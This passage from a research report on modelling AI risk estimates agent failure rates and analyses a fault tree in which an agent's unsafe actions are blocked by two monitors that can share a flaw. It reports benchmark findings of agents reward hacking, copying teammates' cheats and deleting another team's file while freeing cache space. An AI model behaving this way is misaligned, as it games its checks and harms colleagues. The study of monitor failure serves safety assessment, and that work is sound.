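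The rate varies by a factor of 60 depending on which of the three outcomes is counted, and none of the three rates is the failure rate of the driving software. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault. Of the 182 injury crashes, 88 were front-to-rear collisions, and the count doesn't show how often the Waymo car was the one in front. Waymo's counts also leave out software errors that didn't cause a crash.

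Waymo finds 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have over the same distance. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) describes an independent analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covering about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. The analysis found 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes across four cities, but a higher rate than human drivers in Austin. Waymo reports 84 per cent fewer injury crashes there. Both findings can be right because they cover different periods and different kinds of crash.

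The relevant input to a fault tree is Waymo's own crash rate, not its comparison with humans. That rate is fairly stable across cities, from 0.52 injury crashes per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. But even this record is far too short to show that the strictest targets are met. At 20 miles per hour, it amounts to 13.6 million hours, which with no failures would give an upper bound of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, 22 times the hardware limit.

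### How often agents cheat

For agents built on language models, most of the evidence comes from tests. Researchers have repeatedly measured one failure, reward hacking, in which an agent passes a task's checks while violating the task's purpose. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the AI security company Gray Swan, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Among the 20 models tested, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, almost 80 times the figure for Astra. At ten tasks an hour, the figures for Astra and Flash convert to failure rates of 0.08 and 9.9 per hour, which differ by a factor of 123 because the conversion is not linear at high probabilities.

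In one scenario, an agent told to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using. According to Faisal, Gray Swan runs each variant of a scenario five times. More repeats would give more precise rates for these scenarios but little information about others. A model that cheated in none of the 25 scenarios could still, at 95 per cent confidence, cheat in up to 11 per cent of others of the same kind. We also don't know how often similar opportunities arise in real work. If they arise in only one task in 100, a rate of 0.8 per cent in test runs becomes 0.008 per cent of tasks.

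Estimates can differ even more for a single benchmark. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) compares three audits of Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges. One found cheating in 0.3 per cent of logs and another in 3.4 per cent of successful runs. For the third, Kouremetis ran 22 models on 23 tasks with three prompts, audited all 1,518 runs, and found that 37.1 per cent of passes under the ordinary prompt involved cheating.

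Part of the gap arises because the estimates have different denominators. The models passed 41.5 per cent of the tasks, so 37.1 per cent of passes is about 15 per cent of all runs, which is still about 50 times the lowest estimate. Different models, test conditions and detection methods could all contribute to the rest of the gap.

The lowest estimate came from NIST, the US standards agency, which cautions that its current tool may miss some cases of cheating. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, uses a language model to search the records of agents' actions and treats its results as lower bounds. If such a monitor finds half the cases, the true rate is twice the measured one. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants opportunities to cheat and uses a program to detect when agents take them, so it doesn't rely on human or AI judges.

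Reports from real use don't include exposure, the amount of work the agents did, so they can't give a failure rate. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified user reports of misbehaving agents, with 121 classed as severe. The rate of severe reports would be about one in 8,000 if the agents did a million tasks, but about one in 8 million if they did a billion. Nobody knows what share of incidents users report, either. A developer's list of its own incidents, such as OpenAI's, has the same limitation unless it states how much work the agents did. Such lists are still useful for deciding which failures to test for.

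### Does the failure rate stay constant during a task?

The Markov chains in this report assume constant rates. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that AI agents fit this assumption. METR had measured how agents' success rates fall as tasks take humans longer to complete. Ord found that a constant chance of failure per minute of human task time explained the data about as well as METR's own curve. Under this model, each agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

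Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a half-life of 59 minutes, which implies a rate of 0.70 failures per hour of human work. At this constant rate, the agent should complete 19-minute tasks with 80 per cent success, whereas METR measured 15 minutes for that success rate. For 99 per cent success, the tasks must be as short as 51 seconds, about one-seventieth of the half-life. To convert the rate to clock time, we would also need to know how much human work the agent does in an hour.

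Ord abandoned the constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after a new analysis fitted Weibull curves to the same data. These curves allow the failure rate to rise or fall over time, and the analysis found a falling rate for every model. METR's curve fits about equally well, but under the Weibull curve the longest task that an agent can do with 99 per cent success is one-twentieth as long. The data don't show which curve is right. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR study behind these analyses, Kwa and colleagues say that their dataset is too small to measure performance confidently even at 95 per cent success.

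In any case, Zhao shows that these curves can't establish that the failure rate falls within a task. Suppose an agent's failure rate is a constant 0.1 per hour on half of its tasks and a constant 2 per hour on the other half. The average rate over the tasks still running starts at 1.05 per hour and falls to 0.14 after two hours. It falls because most of the hard tasks have failed by then, even though the rate on each task stays constant.

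A controlled experiment by Zhao is also evidence against a fixed failure rate per step. Qwen3-8B, an open language model, worked through chains of 24 or 48 arithmetic steps. Each long chain began with the same 24 steps as a short one. The model got those steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when it continued, so its failure rate on the same steps rose from 13 to 28 per cent. A follow-up attributed most of the difference to the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A failure rate measured on short tasks may therefore be too low for the same work within a longer task.

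*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of long agent tasks, reports a failure rate that rises as the task goes on. It gives an average reliability of 0.61 per step and projects 42 per cent success after eight steps, but eight independent steps at 0.61 would give only 2 per cent. The discrepancy may arise because the average combines agents or tasks with very different reliabilities.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

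A developer may want to know about failures that are too rare to appear in a test. For example, a query that gets a safe answer in the test might still produce a harmful one in one of every thousand attempts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability of a harmful answer for each test query, then extrapolate from the ten highest values to a larger number of queries.

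The trend is a power law in the logarithm of the probability, so each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the exponent by the same factor. If the riskiest of 100 queries has a probability of 10⁻⁶ of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴, that factor is two thirds. Applying it again gives 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or 0.2 per cent, for the riskiest of 10,000 queries, and applying it once more gives 1.7 per cent for the riskiest of 100,000.

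Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, but some misses were large enough to bring the average error to 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the true value 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fits a lognormal distribution to the negative logarithms of the probabilities.

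This takes much less testing than 90,000 queries would, but it assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as queries in real use. The attackers in the experiment also don't adapt to the model's answers. A real attacker who learns from each refusal could find a worse query sooner.

### Asking experts

When data are missing, analysts can ask experts, as nuclear regulators do. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a procedure for AI risks. Each expert studies the risk model and makes estimates alone. The group then discusses the largest disagreements, and everyone estimates again, without having to agree or change their answers. The analysts combine the second set of estimates.

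For a model of ransomware attacks on smaller companies, Barrett, Murray and colleagues (*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, 2025) had human experts estimate how much AI would help the attackers, given which benchmark tasks it could solve. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the size of the damage, than about probabilities. One expert apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a number three times lower. Another gave the same answer for every benchmark task linked to a given risk factor, regardless of the task's difficulty.

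These estimates concern attackers, so they can't supply the failure rate of an AI component, but the pattern of disagreement is still relevant. A probability can't exceed one, which limits how far apart high estimates can be. A failure rate has no upper limit, so experts might disagree about rates as widely as they did about numbers of attackers.

*Scalable Delphi* (2026) explores replacing the human panel with language models, which would make it easier to ask many more questions. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) consider this promising but warn of circularity, because the models giving the estimates are the same kind of system as those being assessed. No one has yet shown that the language models' estimates are accurate in absolute terms.

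Jackson and colleagues, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts on catastrophic misuse and loss of control, are cautious about quantification in general. Nobody can check a model of catastrophic AI risk against past catastrophes, the way insurers check flood models against flood records. Participants doubted that detailed models were worthwhile with such sparse data, and saw more promise in combining many weak sources to get estimates to within an order of magnitude. Even so, such models can be useful for ranking safety measures, since two models may give different sizes for a risk but still show the same measure reducing it most.

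### Why the ranges stay wide

Running the same tests more times reduces only part of the uncertainty, because conditions in use can differ from those in the test. Even small differences can change the failure rate a lot. In Kouremetis's study, stricter instructions against cheating cut the measured tendency to cheat from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent overall, but four models cheated more under some of the stricter instructions. An operator who writes a different prompt therefore can't simply reuse the published rate.

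Failure data from one version of an AI model are also weaker evidence about the next version. Gray Swan's reports on Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Gemini 4 Neon, dated six days apart, give cheating rates of 18.6 and 8.0 per cent. The two models belong to the same generation, which suggests that a rate measured for one model is at best a rough guide to the rates of related models. Participants in the workshop generally agreed that analysts should update a risk model when the evidence changes substantially, for example when a much more capable AI model appears, and not only at fixed intervals. A long record such as Waymo's covers several years of operation, so its average failure rate may not match that of the current software.

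One AI component's failure can also cause another's. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 per cent also cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 per cent still did. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. An agent that rarely fails when tested alone could therefore fail more than twenty times as often in a team.

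Jackson and colleagues note that most current risk models assume independent parameters, although this is rarely justified. One reason for the assumption is that analysts would otherwise have to estimate the dependence between each pair of parameters, and five parameters have 10 pairs, while ten have 45.

### Rates that testing can narrow

Failure rates are much easier to estimate when the model version, prompt and type of task are fixed and failures are fairly common. A few thousand varied tasks are then enough. For example, 80 failures in 10,000 independent tasks give an estimated failure probability of 0.8 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from about 0.6 to 1.0 per cent.

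An analyst can estimate how often a monitor misses harmful actions without waiting for real attacks, by testing it on thousands of actions known to be harmful. If it catches all of 3,000 independent examples, the analyst can be 95 per cent confident that its probability of missing one is below 0.1 per cent. The bound applies only to harmful actions like those in the test, so someone should keep looking for new kinds that the monitor misses.

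Testing many copies at once is also much easier with software than with pumps or cars. At ten tasks an hour each, 1,000 copies of an agent would finish the 3 million tasks needed for a target failure rate of one in a million in under two weeks. It would be much harder to find 3 million sufficiently different tasks that resemble real use, and to detect every failure reliably.

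## What can be concluded when AI failure rates are known only to within orders of magnitude?

If each failure rate could be ten or a hundred times higher or lower than the best guess, no single number is a useful estimate of how likely the system is to fail. We can still draw some conclusions, for example about which of two designs is safer, or how high one rate can be before the system misses its target. A small fault tree with an AI agent and two monitors supports both kinds of conclusion.

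### An agent, two monitors and a shared flaw

The agent takes its first unsafe action at rate *a*. If a monitor is working at that moment, it blocks the action and shuts the agent down permanently. The monitor in use fails at rate *m*, and a cold spare then takes over and fails at the same rate. Because both monitors are of the same type, they can share a flaw, such as an inability to recognise a certain kind of attack. The flaw takes effect at rate *c* and disables both monitors at once. Harm occurs if monitoring has stopped by the time the agent first acts unsafely.

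The top of the tree is a PAND, with the loss of monitoring on the left and the unsafe action on the right. The chain has three working states:

| State | Exits |
|---|---|
| Monitor and spare available | to *spare in use* at rate *m*; to *unmonitored* at rate *c*; to *stopped safely* at rate *a* |
| Spare in use | to *unmonitored* at rate *m* + *c*; to *stopped safely* at rate *a* |
| Unmonitored | to *harm* at rate *a* |

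The first two states both have a total exit rate of *a* + *m* + *c*. From the start, the chain jumps straight to *unmonitored* with probability *c*/(*a* + *m* + *c*). It jumps to *spare in use* with probability *m*/(*a* + *m* + *c*), and from there to *unmonitored* with probability (*m* + *c*)/(*a* + *m* + *c*). An unmonitored agent always causes harm eventually, so

eventual failure probability = [*c*(*a* + *m* + *c*) + *m*(*m* + *c*)] / (*a* + *m* + *c*)².

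The rates below are assumptions for illustration, not estimates for any real agent or monitor. Each has a lognormal distribution:

| Rate | Median (per hour) | Error factor | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe action, *a* | 0.00001 | 10 | 0.000001 to 0.0001 |
| Monitor failure, *m* | 0.0001 | 10 | 0.00001 to 0.001 |
| Shared flaw, *c* | 0.000001 | 100 | 0.00000001 to 0.0001 |

For an agent that does ten tasks an hour, the median of *a* corresponds to one unsafe action per million tasks. The rate of the shared flaw has the widest range because the flaw is the rarest event and the hardest to test for.

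At the medians, the eventual failure probability is 83 per cent, because the agent takes 100,000 hours on average to act unsafely, while the two monitors together last just under 20,000. This figure assumes that nobody maintains the system. If the operator instead checks the monitors every 1,000 hours, replaces any that have failed and repairs any flaw, the mission time *T* is 1,000 hours.

### Two paths to harm

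If the agent first acts unsafely at time *t*, monitoring is still working with probability e^(−(*m*+*c*)*t*)(1 + *mt*), because the flaw must not have taken effect and at most one monitor can have failed. The probability of harm by the mission time is therefore

the integral from 0 to *T* of *a*e^(−*at*) · [1 − e^(−(*m*+*c*)*t*)(1 + *mt*)] d*t*.

When all three rates are small compared with 1/*T*, this is close to

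*caT*²/2 + *m*²*aT*³/6.

The first term is the probability of the shared-flaw path, where a flaw disables both monitors and the agent then acts unsafely. The second is the probability of the double-failure path, where the monitor fails, then the spare fails, and then the agent acts unsafely. The first term is divided by 2 and the second by 6 because two events can occur in 2 orders and three events in 6, and only one order in each case causes harm. At the medians, the shared-flaw path has a probability of 0.000005 and the double-failure path 0.000017. Their sum is about 5 per cent higher than the exact result of 0.0000207.

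Each path is a product of lognormal rates, so it is also lognormal. To find its error factor, we square the logarithms of the rates' error factors, add them, take the square root and exponentiate. For the shared-flaw path, the square root is √((ln 10)² + (ln 100)²) = 5.15, and e^5.15 is about 172. The double-failure path has the same error factor because it contains *m*², which has an error factor of 100.

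This assumes that the monitor and its spare share one unknown rate. If the analyst drew their rates separately, the double-failure path's error factor would be only about 54, and the 95th percentile of its probability would fall from 0.29 to 0.09 per cent. A shared rate does not account for failures with a shared cause, so the tree also needs the separate rate *c*.

The approximation fails when rates are high. With all three rates at their 95th percentiles, it gives 2.2 per cent, while the exact probability is 1.4 per cent. Even higher values of *c* or *m* can make it exceed one. These cases are rare, but they strongly affect the mean, which is 0.29 per cent with the approximation and 0.08 per cent with the exact integral.

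### Conclusions that do not survive

The same assumptions produce very different headline numbers:

| Summary | Probability of harm in 1,000 hours |
|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 0.0000007 |
| Exact result at the median rates | 0.00002 |
| Median | 0.00005 |
| Mean | 0.0008 |
| 95th percentile | 0.003 |

Suppose the target is at most one in 10,000. Solving the chain once at the median rates would suggest that the system meets the target by a factor of five, but comparing the mean with the target would suggest that it misses by a factor of eight. Under these assumptions, the system has about a 60 per cent chance of meeting the target. Sampling guarantees of the kind Badings and colleagues derive would not establish whether it does, because they apply only to the assumed distributions.

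The median is higher than the result at the median rates because either path can raise the total. When *c* is unusually low, the double-failure path still contributes, and when *m* is unusually low, the shared-flaw path still does.

Roughly 70 per cent of the mean comes from the highest 5 per cent of results. The mean also depends on the error factor of *c*. With the median of *c* unchanged, the mean is 0.05 per cent for an error factor of 10 and 0.17 per cent for an error factor of 1,000. No one is likely to have enough data to distinguish these error factors.

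A ranking of the rates at one point is also unreliable. With *a* and *m* at their medians, the elasticities are:

| Shared-flaw rate *c* (per hour) | Share of harm from the shared flaw | Elasticity in *a* | Elasticity in *m* | Elasticity in *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00000001 | 0.3% | 1 | 1.99 | 0.00 |
| 0.000001 | 23% | 1 | 1.54 | 0.23 |
| 0.0001 | 97% | 1 | 0.06 | 0.97 |

At the median of *c*, the monitor's failure rate matters most and the shared flaw least. At its 95th percentile, *c* matters about 15 times as much as *m*.

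### Conclusions that survive

The elasticity in *a* is 1 in every row, so halving the rate of unsafe actions halves the probability of harm whatever the other rates are. This always reduces the probability of harm more than halving *c*, which affects only one path. Halving *m* would reduce it even more if the double-failure path is more than twice as likely as the shared-flaw path, and there is about a 55 per cent probability that it is.

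More frequent checks also help whatever the rates are. If the operator checks the monitors every 500 hours instead of every 1,000, the yearly probability of harm from the shared-flaw path halves and that from the double-failure path falls by three quarters, so the total falls by at least half. This holds only if the checks can find the shared flaw. A check that only confirms that the monitors are running would not reduce the probability of harm from that path.

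The tree also gives firm bounds on the probability of harm within the box where each rate lies between its 5th and 95th percentiles. The probability always rises with *m* and *c*, and it rises with *a* as long as *a* is below 1/*T*, or 0.001 per hour. Its lowest and highest values are therefore at two corners of the box, and the box does not need to be split. The lowest value is 0.00000002 and the highest is 1.4 per cent. Every valuation in the box meets a target of 2 per cent, and none meets a target of one in 100 million. Whether a target between the lowest and highest values is met depends on the rates. Under the assumed distributions, all three rates are inside the box with a probability of 73 per cent.

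Comparing the two paths is easier than estimating either of them, because both contain the factor *a*. Dividing one by the other shows that the shared flaw is the more likely cause of harm when

*c* > *m*²*T*/3.

At the median of *m*, this threshold is 0.0000033 per hour, about three times the median of *c*. Given the uncertainty in both rates, the probability that the shared flaw dominates is about 0.38. The comparison depends on *a* only if unsafe actions are frequent enough that one is likely during the mission. Early actions then matter more, which increases the shared flaw's relative importance because one event can disable monitoring sooner than two.

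Which design is better can depend on the value of *c*. Suppose the operator can either add a third monitor of the same type or replace the spare with an equally reliable monitor of a different type that doesn't share the flaw. Adding the third monitor makes only the double-failure path much less likely, while using a different type does this only for the shared-flaw path. At the median rates, the third monitor reduces the probability of harm to 0.000005 and the different type reduces it to 0.000017. If *c* is ten times higher, the figures are 0.00005 and 0.00002, so the different type is better.

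Testing the agent would not help with this choice, however uncertain *a* is, but testing the monitors would. If tests showed that *m* is 0.00001 per hour, the probability that the shared flaw dominates would rise from 38 to 89 per cent. If they showed that *m* is 0.001 per hour, it would fall to about 2 per cent.

Adding a third monitor of a different type avoids the dilemma. If it is as reliable as a third copy, it is better for every value of the rates, because it protects against both paths. At the medians, it would be about as good as a third copy even if it failed ten times as often. But a monitor that really is different is hard to find. Two AI monitors trained on similar data could miss the same attacks, in which case part of *c* would remain.

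### How large can the shared-flaw rate be?

Instead of guessing *c*, we can ask how large it can be before the system misses its target. If the probability of harm must be at most *p*, rearranging the approximation gives

*c* ≤ 2*p*/(*aT*²) − *m*²*T*/3.

For a target of one in 10,000 and the median values of *a* and *m*, the limit on *c* is 0.000017 per hour, which is 17 times the median of *c*. Under the assumed distribution, *c* has an 84 per cent probability of being below this limit. The overall probability of meeting the target is only about 60 per cent because *a* and *m* are also uncertain.

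The exact limits on *c* for other values are:

| Rate of unsafe actions *a* | *m* = 0.00001 | *m* = 0.0001 | *m* = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.00021 | 0.00021 | none |
| 0.00001 | 0.000020 | 0.000017 | none |
| 0.0001 | 0.0000021 | none | none |

"None" means that the double-failure path alone exceeds the target, so even monitors without a shared flaw would not meet it. If *m* is 0.001 per hour, this is true for every *a* in the table, so the operator should improve the monitors or check them more often before spending money on finding shared flaws.

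The inversion gives a question that a test can answer. To show with 95 per cent confidence that *c* is below 0.000017 per hour, the operator needs about 176,000 hours of monitoring without a shared flaw. A hundred copies would reach this total in about 1,800 hours each, but they must face different conditions because a new kind of attack could disable all of them on the same day.

The operator can also raise the limit on *c* to 0.000038 per hour by checking every 500 hours. The target is then one in 20,000 per interval, which keeps the yearly risk the same.

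### The precedent of the reactor safety study

Nuclear engineers have argued about this kind of calculation since the 1970s. The WASH-1400 study, published in 1975, used fault trees to estimate the probability of a reactor meltdown, although data were scarce. In *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a short history of the project, the NRC acknowledges that the study's summary presented very low accident probabilities with a confidence that hid how uncertain they were.

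The NRC commissioned an outside review of the study, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978). The reviewers could not tell whether the study's probability of a core melt was too high or too low, but they were certain that the study had understated the error bands. Their reasons included scarce data, poor statistics and an inability to quantify common-cause failures. In the monitor tree, this last problem would be like having no good estimate of *c*.

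The nuclear industry disagreed about the direction of the error but agreed that the study had understated its uncertainty. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concludes that the study's mean was most likely too high by a factor of 12, and its error bars too small by a factor of 13.

Lewis and colleagues called the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more widely. They advised avoiding absolute probabilities unless enough data support them and the analyst can quantify the uncertainty. Where data are inadequate, they saw value in mapping the sequences of events that lead to an accident and in calculating bounds.

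They also complained that the NRC had not acted on WASH-1400's ranking of causes, which identified small leaks of reactor coolant, human errors and disturbances in normal operation as important contributors to risk. The ranking was useful even though no one could trust the probabilities. The accident at Three Mile Island, about six months after the review, involved all three causes.

Later experience gives more reason to doubt low risk estimates. Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, compared nuclear risk models with the accident record. The highest of the usual estimates for large releases of radioactivity, one per 100,000 reactor-years, implies about 0.1 releases in the history of nuclear power, but they count two to four. They also found that the models underestimated the frequency of events costing over a billion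 dollars by a factor of about 100.

Sornette and colleagues caution that there have been too few accidents to draw broad conclusions. The comparison is also imperfect because the estimates were for light-water reactors and Chernobyl was a different type. Even so, chance alone is an unlikely explanation, because the probability of two or more releases is about 1 per cent when the expected number is 0.15, the upper end of their range. The accident count depends on whether the three damaged reactors at Fukushima are treated as one event or three. A single tsunami disabled all three, much as the shared flaw disables both monitors.

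### Paths missing from the tree

Sampling *a*, *m* and *c* from wide distributions can't reveal a way to fail that the tree leaves out. The monitor tree assumes that the spare always takes over when the first monitor fails. If the switch to the spare fails with probability *q* and nobody notices, there is another path to harm, with probability *qmaT*²/2. At the median rates, a *q* of 1 per cent adds as much to the probability of harm as the shared flaw does. A *q* of 10 per cent adds 0.00005, more than twice the total for the original tree.

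An analyst who thinks of the switch can add it to the tree, but a failure path that nobody has thought of is a harder problem. Lewis and colleagues considered it impossible in principle for a fault tree to be complete, and wanted analysts to show with reasonable assurance that the omitted contributions are small. Reactor analysts can base this argument on decades of operation. General-purpose AI agents have a short record and work in settings that their developers cannot list in advance, so the argument is much weaker for them.

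Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2022) make a more fundamental objection in *A Note on Probability Quantification for Protective System Efficacy Analysis*. They argue that some events critical to the safety of protective systems can't have a probability in the mathematical sense, and that this limits what regulators can learn from calculated probabilities. If they are right, a wider distribution would not solve the problem, because these events have no probability for it to describe.

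Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues report on concluded that many current AI risk models may in effect give lower bounds on risk, because their coverage is incomplete. A lower bound can be good enough for finding the most important known path or comparing safety measures, but showing that a system is safe requires an upper bound.

Assuming the worst about whatever the model omits can give an upper bound. If the switch always fails, *q* is 1 and its path has a probability of 0.0005 at the median rates, which would be acceptable for a target of one in 1,000. But the switch would then account for 96 per cent of the calculated harm and look like the obvious thing to fix, even if it almost never failed. The NRC warns in its guidance that conservative estimates can hide the real contributors to risk in this way, and sees their main use as showing that an omitted item is too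 small to matter.

Some models include a "leak" term, an extra probability for all the paths they omit. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues acknowledge its importance but set it to zero for simplicity. An analyst could instead reserve part of the one-in-10,000 target for unknown paths. Reserving half would lower the limit on *c* from 0.000017 to about 0.000007 per hour. Half is an arbitrary share, but zero is also arbitrary and almost certainly too low.

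### Is the model still worth building?

The best argument for the model is that operators have to choose how many monitors to buy and how often to check them, whether or not they calculate. Without a model, an operator might add a third copy of the same monitor and assume the system is much safer, overlooking that all three could share a flaw. The tree makes that assumption visible, and the inequality *c* > *m*²*T*/3 shows when it matters.

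Putting numbers in a model also makes its errors easier to detect. Murray and colleagues point out that a forecast of a tenfold increase in damage is much easier to refute than a forecast of a "significant" one. The monitor tree is even easier to check, because its parts fail much more often than the whole system. In a thousand deployments of 1,000 hours each, the median rates imply about 10 blocked unsafe actions, 100 monitor failures and one shared flaw, but only 0.02 cases of harm. If the operator's records show 200 blocked actions, *a* is about 20 times higher than assumed, and the operator can learn this before anyone is harmed.

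These arguments support a small model better than a large one. Jackson and colleagues point out that extra detail can give a false sense of accuracy when data are sparse. Murray and colleagues chose Bayesian networks over Markov models partly because Markov models have large state spaces and need parameters that people rarely observe. The monitor tree needs only three rates, and its approximate formula fits on one line. A tree with 30 unknown AI failure rates would be much harder to defend, even though the software could solve it.

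The model is hardest to defend when someone uses it to claim that a system is safe. A result of 0.00002 looks precise, and a reader who sees only that number can't know that the mean is 40 times higher or that the model omits the switch. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) recommends giving a range instead of a single probability, and stating how strong the knowledge behind it is. For the monitor tree, a range from 0.0000007 to 0.003 would be less misleading than any single value. It would need a note that all three rates are assumptions, that the range covers only the two modelled paths, and that the true probability could lie outside it.

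Jackson and colleagues also suggest recording the assumption and evidence behind each parameter, so that people know what to revise when something changes. For example, if the operator replaces the agent with a new model, *a* needs new evidence. The comparison between the monitor designs doesn't depend on *a*, so it still holds if the monitors work as well on the new agent as on the old one. If the new agent behaves in ways the monitors don't recognise, *m* and *c* need new evidence too.
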